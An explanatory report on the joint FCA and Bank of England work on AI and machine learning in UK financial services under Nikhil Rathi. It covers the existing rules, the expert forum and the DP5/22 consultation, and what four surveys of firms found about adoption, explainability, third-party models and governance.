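# Nikhil Rathi and the joint FCA and Bank of England work on AI and machine learning

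## The regulators, the existing rules and Rathi's role

Nikhil Rathi has been chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) since October 2020. The FCA regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. During his tenure, the FCA and the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, have jointly studied how financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. They convened a forum of outside experts, ran a public consultation and surveyed firms several times. Throughout this work, they have considered whether regulators can handle AI by clarifying existing rules or need new ones. The answer depends a good deal on what the existing rules require and which firms they cover.

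### Who regulates what

In October 2022, three financial regulators set out their remits in a joint discussion paper on AI, the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022). The Bank is responsible for monetary and financial stability. It also supervises some market infrastructure, such as the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, promotes the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and some large investment firms, which roughly means checking that they can absorb losses and pay what they owe. The FCA's overall aim is to make financial markets work well. As part of that, it must protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition.

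A bank answers to both the PRA and the FCA. Many other firms, including plenty of lenders and brokers, answer to the FCA alone.

A single AI system can concern all three authorities for different reasons. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. If the model rejects good borrowers from one ethnic group, that is a consumer protection problem for the FCA, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission may have a discrimination case. If the model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank may hold too little capital, which concerns the PRA. If most large banks use similar models and all cut lending in the same bad month, that threatens financial stability, which is the Bank of England's responsibility. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also has authority wherever the model uses personal data.

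### Rathi's office and the names on the joint work

Rathi came to the FCA from the London Stock Exchange, where he was chief executive, and had earlier worked at the Treasury. The Bank of England's *Nikhil Rathi* page dates his term from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2030. The expert forum, the AI Public-Private Forum (AIPPF), first met on 12 October 2020, eleven days after he started.

Rathi inherited the project. The Bank announced the forum in mid-2019, and the Bank and the FCA published its terms of reference in January 2020, months before his appointment. They had published a first joint report on machine learning in October 2019, according to the FCA's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* page.

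Rathi is responsible for the FCA as an institution. According to its *Chief Executive* page, he leads the organisation and carries out the strategy that its board agrees. He presumably had a large part in shaping that strategy. He also sits on two Bank of England committees, the Prudential Regulation Committee and the Financial Policy Committee, which oversees financial stability.

Other people fronted the AI work. Dave Ramsden, the Bank's deputy governor for markets and banking, co-chaired the forum throughout. The minutes of the first meeting, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2020), list Sheldon Mills, the FCA's executive director for consumers and competition, as the other co-chair. By the fourth and last quarterly meeting, in October 2021, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, had replaced him. Ramsden and Rusu signed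 the foreword to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022). Mills, Rusu and Victoria Saporta, then the Bank's executive director for prudential policy, signed the foreword to DP5/22.

Rathi signed neither DP5/22 nor the forum's report. DP5/22 is evidence of what the FCA thought while he ran it, but it would be a mistake to quote it as his own words. Apart from the foreword and a section on how the forum came about, the forum's report gives the views of the outside members, who took part in a personal capacity. The Bank and the FCA disclaimed those views and warned readers not to take them as a sign of future policy.

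### AI, model risk, explainability and drift

The authorities define AI loosely as "computer systems able to perform tasks which previously required human intelligence", together with the theory behind such systems. Machine learning is a branch of AI in which a model derives its rules from data and can keep adjusting them, whereas people usually write the rules and set the parameters of a traditional financial model.

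The boundary between AI and conventional models is unclear. The authorities pointed out in DP5/22 that some conventional models in insurance and banking, which nobody would call AI, can be just as hard to understand. They had no AI definition in their rulebooks at the time and asked whether they should add one. A shared definition would give firms and regulators a common language. But it might become outdated quickly, and it would give firms a reason to label their systems as something else. The authorities used a broad scope for their surveys, where the exact wording matters less. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the 2026 questionnaire covered foundation models (large general-purpose models), generative AI and AI agents.

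To illustrate the other terms, suppose a lender has 10,000 personal loans of £10,000 each and loses £6,000 whenever a borrower defaults. Its model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, so the lender sets aside £1.8 million (300 × £6,000). In fact 5% default, and the lender loses £3 million.

The missing £1.2 million is an example of model risk leading to actual harm. The PRA defines model risk as the potential for harm from errors in a model or from using its output in the wrong way. The lender's model could be accurate for personal loans and still do damage if somebody used it to price loans to small businesses. The PRA also counts breaches of the law and damage to a firm's reputation as harm.

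At a large bank, the error can also affect how much capital the bank holds. Some banks have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models, which use the probability of default as an input. If that estimate is too low, the bank's capital is probably too low as well. DP5/22 uses much the same case to show how an opaque model could threaten a bank's soundness.

Explainability is how far people can say why a model gave a particular output. If the lender scores applicants on eight factors with fixed weights, an employee can tell a rejected applicant that two missed payments made the difference. If the model combines hundreds of inputs through thousands of small decision rules, the employee may be unable to give a short, honest answer. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* has a slightly different emphasis, treating explainability as how well people can grasp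 a model's workings in non-technical terms. The PRA separates this from interpretability, the ease of predicting what a model will do. It expects model risk to be higher where a model is hard to explain or predict.

Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions no longer match a model's training data. In data drift, the inputs change. For example, the lender trained its model mostly on salaried employees, but half the applicants are now self-employed. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, so applicants with the same recorded characteristics as before default more often because interest rates have risen. At the forum's first meeting, members discussed a recent example. Covid-19 had changed consumer behaviour in ways the training data didn't cover, and the performance of models had shifted. Their remedy was to monitor models continuously, instead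 of validating them at fixed points as firms had been used to doing.

Drift and poor explainability make each other worse. A lender that cannot explain why its model rejects people will have more trouble noticing that the reasons are out of date.

### The rules that already apply

UK financial regulation is mostly technology-neutral, meaning that the rules set duties and outcomes and do not usually require or ban a particular technology. In DP5/22 the authorities kept open the option of technology-specific rules and guidance. They already had some for cloud computing and algorithmic trading, so AI-specific rules would have had precedents. The authorities have still kept signalling that they will oversee AI through the existing frameworks, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech's *AI in FS* (2026) reports.

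**The Consumer Duty** is the FCA's main tool for protecting retail customers. It has applied since 31 July 2023 to products open to sale or renewal, and since 31 July 2024 to closed ones. Its central principle is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, fair value, clear communication and customer support.

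None of this mentions algorithms, but it still applies to them. The lender in the example may charge riskier borrowers more, but if its model produces different prices or value for different groups of customers, the lender should be able to monitor, explain and justify the difference, according to DP5/22. That is fairly close to an explainability requirement, except that the firm only has to explain the outcome for customers, which it may be able to do without fully understanding the model's internals.

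**The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)** makes named senior people personally accountable for their areas of a firm. In banks, insurers and FCA-only firms in the regime's "enhanced" tier, each activity and business area must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it. That responsibility already covers any use of AI, even if the manager's job description doesn't mention it.

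It is less clear which senior manager owns the loan model. The executive in charge of lending answers for lending decisions, the chief operations function for technology systems, and the chief risk function for risk controls, so any of the three could plausibly be responsible. The regulators could settle this with a *prescribed responsibility*, a specific duty that a firm must assign to a named senior manager. None existed for AI in October 2022, when the authorities asked in DP5/22 whether to create one, but they said AI was arguably not yet important or widespread enough in firms to justify it.

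To punish a senior manager when something goes wrong in their area, the regulator has to show that the firm breached a requirement there and that the manager failed to take *reasonable steps* to prevent or stop the breach. These are the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. If the loan model drifts and treats a group of customers unfairly for a year, the question is whether the head of lending should have looked at default rates every month, ordered an independent test, or refused to use a model that nobody could explain. The guidance in force in 2022 drew on past enforcement cases and did not mention autonomous decision-making technology. The authorities suggested working out what is reasonable at each stage of a system's life, from testing before launch to putting right any harm afterwards.

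A year earlier, Ramsden had suggested to the forum that AI poses a distinct challenge for governance because it can increasingly make decisions on its own, which can reduce or remove human judgement in a regime that relies on individual accountability.

The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff whose roles could do serious harm. Their firm must certify that they are fit for the job. People who approve trading algorithms already need this certificate, and DP5/22 raised the idea of an equivalent for AI.

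**The PRA's model risk principles** go into the most detail about models themselves. They come from *SS1/23*, a supervisory statement published in May 2023 and in effect since 17 May 2024. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governing them, developing and using them soundly, validating them independently, and limiting the remaining risk. They apply regardless of the technology, and the PRA explicitly includes AI.

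Under SS1/23 a bank keeps an inventory of its models and rates each one for materiality and complexity. A senior manager takes overall responsibility for the framework. The bank also sets thresholds for acceptable performance and criteria for rebuilding a model that breaches them, which is in effect a procedure for drift. If the bank buys a model from a supplier, it must satisfy itself that the model has been validated to the same standard as its own. A bank may consider explainability, among other factors, when rating a model's complexity, but SS1/23 sets no minimum level of explainability.

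The scope is narrower than the title suggests. The PRA applies SS1/23 to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and PRA-designated investment firms that have approval to calculate regulatory capital with internal models. For those firms it covers every model that informs business decisions, including ones that have nothing to do with capital. It does not cover:

- banks, building societies and investment firms without that approval
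- UK branches of foreign firms
- credit unions
- insurers and reinsurers

Firms that only the FCA regulates are outside it too, since the PRA does not supervise them. The PRA originally proposed to include all UK-incorporated banks and building societies, but narrowed the scope in its final policy. Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* describes the narrower scope as initial, with the PRA due to clarify later how the policy would apply to banks without internal models.

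If a large bank and a smaller consumer lender regulated only by the FCA buy the same loan model from the same supplier, only the bank has to inventory, rate and independently validate it under SS1/23. The Consumer Duty applies to both. Beyond that, the FCA has to rely on general requirements for the smaller lender, such as its principle that firms keep adequate risk management systems, and on the SM&CR, which in its lighter tiers does not require a senior manager for every business area.

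### The joint publications

- **October 2019:** first joint survey report, *Machine learning in UK financial services*
- **October 2020 to October 2021:** minutes of the forum's four quarterly meetings
- **17 February 2022:** the forum's final report
- **2022:** second survey report, *Machine learning in UK financial services*
- **11 October 2022:** DP5/22, the discussion paper on AI and machine learning
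- **October 2023:** FS2/23, the feedback statement on responses to DP5/22
- **21 November 2024:** third survey report, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024)
- **26 October 2026:** fourth survey report, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026)

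## What the expert forum and the consultation found

The AIPPF brought 21 people together for a year, and the consultation drew 54 written responses. The results show what informed people, mostly from the industry, thought the risks were and what they wanted from regulators. Neither exercise tested any AI systems or measured how they affected customers.

### The forum

More than 100 people applied to join the AIPPF. The Bank of England's final report on the forum lists 21 members, ten of whom worked for banks, insurers, payment companies or investment managers. Most of the others came from technology and data suppliers, including two from Amazon Web Services and one each from Microsoft, IBM and Experian. Two were academics, and nobody came from a consumer group. The members knew a lot about how firms build and buy AI, but most worked for companies that any new rules would affect. The report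 does not show which member held which view, or how many agreed.

After the opening meeting, the members discussed data, model risk and governance at one quarterly meeting each, with workshops in between. They thought many of AI's benefits and risks came from the data rather than the algorithms. They worried especially about "alternative" data such as satellite images, biometrics and readings from devices in cars. Firms often buy this data from suppliers and may not know how it was collected, or even whether they can legally use it. The main international standard for large banks' risk data, BCBS 239, requires accuracy and completeness but not representativeness. A lender's records could meet it and still include hardly any self-employed borrowers. The members suggested that firms document where their data come from, audit how they use them, and attach a short "data card" describing each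 dataset's contents.

On model risk, they thought most of the problems were old ones that AI made worse through its scale, speed and, above all, complexity. They wanted firms to keep a complete inventory of their AI applications and to be able to justify using AI where something simpler would produce similar results. They also recommended arranging a backup before launch, such as a simple model that the firm can switch to while it retrains the main one.

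It was harder to decide when to review models that keep learning. A firm may have to repeat its whole review of a model after a material change, but these models change in many small steps, and there was no guidance on when the steps add up to a new model. Some firms set a high threshold for what counts as material because reviews are slow and expensive. The members proposed that firms decide in advance which parts of a model may adapt and how far. Most AI in finance was static at the time, so this was mainly a future problem.

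They also asked the Bank and the FCA to consider model risk rules like SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve guidance that some UK banks were already using as a template. The PRA consulted on its own principles four months later.

The members thought that a good explanation depends on who needs it. A rejected borrower wants to know the reason, whereas a data scientist needs to know how the model works, so a firm may need separate methods for customers, regulators and its own staff. If it cannot explain a model, it should consider explaining the safeguards around it. For specialists, they described two techniques:

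- SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and uses it to work out how much each input contributed to a prediction.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) builds a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single prediction, so that people can read an approximate explanation from the simple model.

Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 3% chance of default and one particular applicant 8%. SHAP might attribute four percentage points of the difference to missed payments and two to existing debts, and subtract one for a long time in the same job. This is useful, but it only describes what the model did. If missed payments no longer predict default as well as they used to, SHAP will still show that they raised the model's estimate. The members didn't think any one technique had proved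 better than the others. They doubted that customers needed this much detail, and suggested that firms tell them which data was used and which factors mattered most.

The forum's members recommended that a central body in each firm set the standards for AI and that the business areas using it answer for the results. They left open whether one senior manager or several should have overall responsibility. They were also concerned about skills. A firm's risk and audit teams usually check the work of its business areas, but they can't properly challenge a model that only the data scientists who built it understand.

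### From data to models to governance

In DP5/22, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA took up the forum's three topics. The central question was whether clarifying existing rules would be enough or AI needed a new approach. The regulators already leaned towards clarification, and in the foreword they described their own approach as largely limited to clarifying how the existing rules apply and filling any gaps.

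They described risk as building up in three stages, which a loan model can illustrate:

1. **Data:** the lender trains the model mostly on salaried employees, so the data do not represent the self-employed people who now apply.
2. **Models:** the model learns patterns that hold for employees and misjudges everybody else. If it is complex, the staff may not see why. If it updates itself, the error may change from month to month.
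3. **Governance:** the lender's risk committee sees a single accuracy figure that looks fine. No executive clearly owns the model, and nobody on the board knows enough to ask about the self-employed.

The damage depends on what the firm uses the model for and how autonomous it is. Bad data mostly hurts consumers in lending, but in trading it may threaten the firm or even the market. A person who reviews each decision can catch errors, but the authorities warned of "automation bias", where reviewers simply accept the system's recommendations. Reviewers may also overrule a correct answer because they can't interpret it.

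The authorities used bank capital as one example. Models that adapt continuously are more prone to drift, and if a bank uses models that are also opaque to calculate its required capital, it may end up with the wrong amount.

DP5/22 has no figures for this, but it is possible to work some out. Suppose the lender from the earlier example, with £100 million of personal loans, is such a bank. As before, its model predicts 3% defaults, the true rate is 5%, and it loses 60% of every loan that defaults. The international Basel formula for ordinary retail loans estimates how many borrowers would default in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. The bank covers the losses it expects in an ordinary year with provisions, and holds capital against the rest. Leaving aside any add-ons, the results are roughly:

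| | Model's estimate (3%) | True rate (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in a very bad year | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Losses in that year | £8.5 million | £10.1 million |
| Expected losses in an ordinary year | £1.8 million | £3.0 million |
| Required capital | £6.7 million | £7.1 million |

The capital requirement is only £0.4 million too low. But the bank has also set aside £1.2 million too little for ordinary losses and, ignoring interest income, has to cover that shortfall from its capital. This leaves it with about £5.5 million of capital, when with a correct model it would have held £7.1 million.

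Opacity probably matters more for fixing this than for noticing it. A bank can compare actual defaults with its forecast however complicated the model is, but with a simple model it can also find out which factor has stopped predicting defaults. The error can also leave the bank holding more capital than it needs. The authorities also pointed out that AI may predict defaults more accurately, which would improve the capital calculation.

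In 2022 this concern was mostly about the future. The forum's members reported that the vast majority of credit models were still linear regressions, a simple and long-established technique. Some banks had started using AI for credit assessments but not for calculating capital. This created a separate problem, because the Basel rules expect a bank to use the same logic for both.

### Pricing and the gaps in existing rules

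Under the Consumer Duty, a lender may charge riskier borrowers more, but DP5/22 adds that the price must still be reasonable for what customers get. A lender's model might identify customers who rarely shop around and charge them more than equally risky customers who do. The authorities warned that such price discrimination could breach the Duty if it leads to poor outcomes for a group of customers. A firm that finds its product no longer offers fair value must act to correct this.

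Removing race or sex from a model's inputs is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for them. A discriminatory model could breach both the Equality Act and the FCA's rules.

The authorities acknowledged weaknesses in the rules on model risk. In October 2022 these covered only particular uses, such as capital models and stress tests. They did not mention AI, and there was no explicit guidance on explaining AI models. The PRA was consulting on draft principles at the time and had asked whether they were adequate for AI.

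The authorities raised the possibility of adding a new senior management function for AI to the SM&CR, as well as a prescribed responsibility. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, had similarly recommended that regulators consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI. It also wanted firms to test their models continuously and be able to shut them off with a "kill switch".

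### The responses

The consultation closed on 10 February 2023, and the authorities published their summary of the responses that October as the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which the FCA numbers *FS23/6* (2023). Industry bodies sent almost a quarter of the 54 responses and banks another fifth. Some responses gave a consumer perspective, including one from a research charity, the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *Money and Mental Health’s response to the Bank of England/Financial Conduct Authority* (2023).

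The authorities anonymised the responses and used their own judgement to group them into themes. They mostly reported what "most", "several" or "some" respondents thought, without numbers, and not everyone answered every question, so "most" might mean 30 organisations or only ten. The authorities also stated that FS2/23 contains no policy proposals and does not signal future ones, so it would be wrong to cite the majority view as the FCA's conclusion.

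Most respondents opposed a legal definition of AI for financial services, citing much the same drawbacks that the authorities had identified, including that it could cover too much or too little. The International Regulatory Strategy Group (2023), a City of London industry body, pointed out that cash machines would count as AI under a literal reading of one common definition, because they do work that bank tellers used to do. The group preferred to focus on how far a system acts without human oversight and how far it can change its own workings, because these features create the new risks.

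The minority thought a definition would prevent firms from interpreting requirements differently. Some respondents said the need for a definition depended on whether regulators wrote rules specifically for AI. If they did, firms would have to know which systems the rules covered. Under technology-neutral rules, the definition would matter much less. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for actuaries, took a middle position in its response, *Bank of England Discussion Paper DP5/22 Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023). It expected a list of current algorithms to be out of date within a couple of years, but thought regulators still needed a broad description of what they meant by AI.

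### Who should be accountable

Most respondents also opposed a new prescribed responsibility for AI. Several said that firms use AI in too many places for such a responsibility to make sense, or that existing responsibilities already cover AI. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries pointed out that in an insurer, one person might have to oversee AI in sales, marketing, claims, underwriting and pricing. The International Regulatory Strategy Group feared that an "AI czar" would weaken accountability. It argued that if AI drives a bank's trading decisions, the executive in charge of trading should answer for them.

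Supporters of the change thought it would give firms an incentive to oversee AI properly, and two responses added that regulators would have a single person to contact. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, did not believe the existing SM&CR was sufficient. It called for a dedicated senior management function covering AI, including AI from outside suppliers, from before launch through to redress. It also wanted firms to record AI decisions and the reasons for them, so that people could challenge the decisions later. But it saw no need for a separate AI regime.

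The authorities reported no significant difference of opinion between sectors. But the panel's letter shows that at least one consumer body disagreed sharply with the majority on this point, which is easy to miss in an anonymised summary.

On governance in general, the executive summary of FS2/23 makes a slightly stronger claim than the detailed section. The summary reports that respondents considered existing structures sufficient, while the detailed section reports that most thought the structures were either already sufficient or being adapted by firms to make them so.

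Most respondents nevertheless wanted guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI, provided it was practical. A senior manager can think the regime is sound and still want to know what would count as a defence if a model goes wrong. The forum's members had suggested steps including staff training, good documentation, suitable risk controls and clear lines of responsibility. Some respondents opposed further guidance, and three of them thought it could duplicate existing material or cause confusion.

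### Model risk, explainability and fairness

Respondents considered the PRA's model risk principles sufficient to cover AI, but wanted parts of them strengthened or clarified. The consultation closed about three months before the PRA published the final version, SS1/23, so respondents were presumably judging the draft, whose scope the PRA later narrowed. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence that the final version is sufficient.

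One group asked for more clarity on explainability. Several responses recommended that firms use measures such as SHAP and LIME, but these measures don't establish how much explanation is enough. Other respondents wanted to know how to rate the risk of an AI model.

Several respondents also asked what bias and fairness mean for AI under the Equality Act and the Consumer Duty. Respondents listed at least six statistical measures of fairness, and some noted that these reflect different ideas of what is fair. For example, a lender could approve the same share of men and women, or the same share of the men and women who would go on to repay. If repayment rates differ between the two groups, it usually cannot do both. The Financial Services Consumer Panel wanted the FCA to issue guidance on the Duty and AI, with examples and case studies. Firms and consumer representatives had fairly similar views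 on this.

### Third-party AI

Respondents were worried about AI from outside suppliers. They said suppliers did not always give firms enough information to govern their products, and some thought not all firms had the expertise to assess the products. Respondents also expected firms to buy more ready-made AI, which could leave many firms dependent on the same few suppliers and spread one supplier's failure across the financial system.

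The forum found that suppliers usually use contracts to pass responsibility to the firms that buy their models. This is partly reasonable because many firms retrain a bought model on their own data, but it can leave a firm responsible for a model it did not build and cannot fully inspect. Respondents wanted suppliers to provide evidence of responsible development, independent validation and continuing oversight.

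Many also asked the regulators for more guidance. The PRA already has detailed expectations for outsourcing and other suppliers, including extra controls for "high risk" arrangements. The International Regulatory Strategy Group, an industry body, warned that separate AI guidance could create a second, different "high risk" category for the same supplier.

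## What four surveys of firms found

The surveys asked firms what they were doing with AI, while the forum and the consultation collected opinions. The Bank of England and the FCA published the latest survey on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses that responded, 86% were using AI. Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can take steps towards a goal with some independence. Of those firms, 80% had deployed agents but just 2% had given them broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's news report *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026).

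There were three earlier surveys. The first, in 2019, predates Rathi's time at the FCA. The other three compare as follows:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 October 2022 | 21 November 2024 | 26 October 2026 |
| Responses | 71 | 118 | 196 (105 in full) |
| Subject | Machine learning | AI, including foundation models | AI, including generative AI and agents |
| Firms using it | 58% | 75% | 86% |
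| Third-party share of all systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

### Who answered

In 2022 the regulators sent the questionnaire to 168 firms they had chosen, according to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022). The Bank tried to cover every type of firm it supervises, and added a few small ones because they were advanced in machine learning. The FCA used a representative list of firms from sectors such as consumer credit, fund management and payments, plus firms that had answered in 2019. The Bank got replies from 70% of its firms and the FCA from 21% (20 out of 95). No small fintech companies or start-ups replied. The regulators warned that firms already using machine learning may have been more likely to respond, and that the findings do not represent the whole industry.

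The 2024 sample also leaned towards banks and insurers. The Bank of England counted 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks among the 118 respondents, which leaves 31 firms for consumer lending, investment, payments and other sectors. The authorities did not say in the 2024 report how they picked the firms or how many declined. The 2026 survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July. Burges Salmon posted the link on its website, so firms could presumably take part without an invitation.

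At least in 2022 and 2024, the surveys had the least information about firms that only the FCA regulates. This is unfortunate because the PRA's model risk principles do not cover those firms.

Voluntary self-reports can show that a practice exists, which problems firms will admit to, and roughly how the respondents' AI is changing, but not how common a practice or problem is across the industry or whether a reported control works. Firms are also answering the authorities that supervise them, so an admission of weakness is probably more reliable than a claim of strength. The surveys did not test any models or measure what happened to customers. DIGIT reports that the Bank and the FCA presented the 2026 results as evidence about the participating firms only.

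### Adoption

Some of the rise from 58% to 75% to 86% surely reflects real growth, but the regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons.

The headline figure in the original 2022 report was 72% of firms "using or developing" machine learning. The 2024 report splits this into 58% already using it and 14% planning to. The comparable figure for 2019 was 67%, so the increase between the first two surveys was only five percentage points, again with a different sample. The 67% is not comparable with the later 75% and 86%, which leave out firms that were still developing or planning their systems.

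The mix of firms surveyed can change the result even if no firm changes what it does. In 2024, 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks used AI, and together they made up 31% of the sample. Across the whole sample, 75% of firms used AI, which implies that about two-thirds of the remaining firms did. If insurers and international banks had made up half of the sample, the overall figure would have been about 80%.

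Non-response adds to the uncertainty. About 41 of the 71 firms that replied in 2022 were using machine learning. The true share among all the firms asked could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 97 firms that did not reply used it, to 82%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone does not rule them out.

A government survey suggests that adoption rates depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. In early 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, according to the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The regulators had published their figure of 75% only months earlier. The government's category includes estate agents and other property businesses, so the two figures cover different groups of firms. Firm size probably also explains a good part of the gap, since across the economy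 larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI.

Firms also vary widely in how much AI they use. In 2024 the median respondent had nine uses for AI, while the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. In 2026 almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems, and the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Percentages of *systems* therefore mostly describe a few very large users, whereas percentages of *firms* give a small broker the same weight as a global bank.

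The kind of AI that firms use has also changed. Foundation models made up 17% of uses in 2024, while generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. The categories are not identical, but the increase is too large for definitions to explain much of it. Operations and IT grew from about 22% of systems to 31%, and no other business area had more than 11%. Much of the growth has therefore been in back-office work rather than in the loan decisions that were the main concern of the forum and DP5/22.

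### How well firms understand their AI

In 2022 firms ranked explainability and interpretability as the greatest risk that machine learning posed to them, though they rated it low to medium. In 2024 the regulators asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Among those using or planning to use AI, about 100 of the 118 respondents, 34% said they had a complete understanding and 46% said they had a partial one. The authorities attributed the lack of understanding largely to models from outside suppliers.

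Most firms were nevertheless using some method to explain their models. Of the firms using AI in 2024, 81% had at least one such method, and more than half had three or more. The most popular were:

- **Feature importance (72% of firms)**, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they affect its predictions overall. It could tell a lender that missed payments matter most across all its applicants.
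- **Shapley values (64%)**, the method behind SHAP, which explains individual predictions.

Although 81% of firms had explanation methods, only 34% fully understood their AI. Both figures can be true because a firm can count a method that works on only some of its models. These two methods suit models with a fixed list of inputs, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and was the most common type in 2024, at 32% of uses. They are much less helpful for a language model that summarises a customer's complaint, where the inputs are all the words in the complaint and the output is a paragraph. Generative AI now makes up more than half of reported systems, so the 2024 figures for explanation methods are probably a poor guide to most of the AI that firms use today.

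According to Wraight, 77% of respondents to the 2026 survey reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built in-house, but only 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. (A few firms must have reported both, since 24% and 81% total more than 100%.) A Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), says the 24% refers to the third-party systems that firms consider most important. If that is right, most firms lack deep knowledge even of those.

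Firms decided for themselves what counted as "deep knowledge", which could mean anything from reading the code to having a competent team on hand. Still, the same firms answered both questions, so differences in who took part cannot explain the gap. Firms also have little reason to tell a regulator they know less than they do. For both reasons, the gap is one of the more persuasive findings in the four surveys.

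A contract can't fully replace this knowledge. If a lender's bought-in model drifts, the contract may entitle the lender to compensation, but it won't identify the customers the model has assessed wrongly.

### Third-party AI

Firms implemented 76% of their AI internally in 2019 and 83% in 2022, so the share from outside suppliers fell from 24% to 17%. It then rose to 33% and later to 39%. The timing of the rise fits the spread of foundation models, which few financial firms could build themselves, although the surveys don't establish the cause.

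The regulators count a system as third-party when a supplier does most of the development or deployment. A bank that builds its own customer service tool on top of a supplier's language model could reasonably call the tool internal. The 2022 report described the line between internal and external as increasingly blurred. The 39% therefore probably understates how much firms depend on outside technology.

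The ten biggest users also strongly affect this figure. If they bought a quarter of their systems from suppliers and the other firms bought half, the total would still be 39%. The typical firm might depend on suppliers considerably more than the figure suggests, or less.

The more striking change is among high-materiality systems, those that a firm itself rates as highly important to its business or customers. Suppliers provided 35% of these in 2024 and 53% in 2026. In 2024 firms rated 16% of their third-party systems as high-materiality, the same as for AI overall, so a bought-in system was about as likely to be important as any other. By 2026 this had changed. Out of every 1,000 systems reported:

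- About 390 came from suppliers, and 37 of those were high-materiality (9.5%).
- About 610 were internal, and 33 of those were high-materiality (5.4%).

Bought-in systems were thus nearly twice as likely to be important.

In 2026, 7% of all systems had a high rating, less than half the share two years earlier. Wraight reports that the number of high-rated systems still rose, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled. Firms seem to have added many minor tools while the number of important ones grew slowly.

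Some of the rise to 53% could come from a change in which firms responded. A small lender may have only one AI system, a credit model bought from a third party, and rate it as highly important. If more such firms took part in 2026, the third-party share would rise even if no firm had changed its practice. Firms may also have become stricter about what they call high-materiality. Neither explanation seems likely to account for all 18 percentage points, but the published percentages aren't enough to separate the effects.

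When asked about difficulties with governance, 54% of firms picked applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models, and 49% picked overseeing systems that third parties provide or strongly influence. In addition, 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. Forty per cent rate dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so in one to three years.

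### Concentration among suppliers

Many firms also rely on the same few companies. In 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. In 2024 the top three made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named, and in 2022 the top two served 75% of the firms that used cloud services. Concentration was high each time, but the regulators measured something slightly different in each survey, so the figures don't show a clear trend.

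The market for models was also becoming more concentrated. The top three providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

All these figures count relationships, regardless of size or importance. A bank that runs its payments on one provider's cloud and stores old training videos on another's has two relationships, but only a failure of the first could stop customers from paying their rent. One failure could also hit many firms on the same day. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI developments were deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

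### Governance and monitoring

In 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews of systems and leakage testing, which presumably checks whether a system exposes confidential data.

Even if every firm that monitored its AI also had a policy, at least 40% or so of the 105 firms had a policy but no ongoing monitoring. Drift happens after launch, so a firm with a good policy will still miss it unless somebody keeps checking. The forum's members had recommended continuous monitoring for this reason.

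The result is some evidence against the view of most consultation respondents that existing governance was sufficient or would become so. It does not refute that view, because firms can apply a well-designed structure badly. Some firms may also monitor their models under general risk procedures and not have reported this as AI monitoring. In 2024, for instance, 88% of firms using AI said they tracked measures such as accuracy, though that question was about metrics for judging a model's effectiveness, so the two results are not directly comparable. The regulators would have to inspect firms' records to find out how many AI systems go unmonitored.

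In 2024, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework, and 72% of those using or planning to use it held executive leadership accountable for particular uses. But 64% also named developers and data scientists, and 57% named business users. Most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it could also lead each person to assume that someone else is checking a loan model, which is the problem the SM&CR is meant to prevent.

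The surveys modestly support firms' preference for clarification over new rules. In 2022, 47% of respondents said that PRA or FCA regulation constrained their use of machine learning, but only 5% called it a large constraint. In 2024, 23% said the Consumer Duty was burdensome and 13% said it was unclear. Firms are not neutral judges of their own regulation, and these questions could not show whether customers needed more protection.

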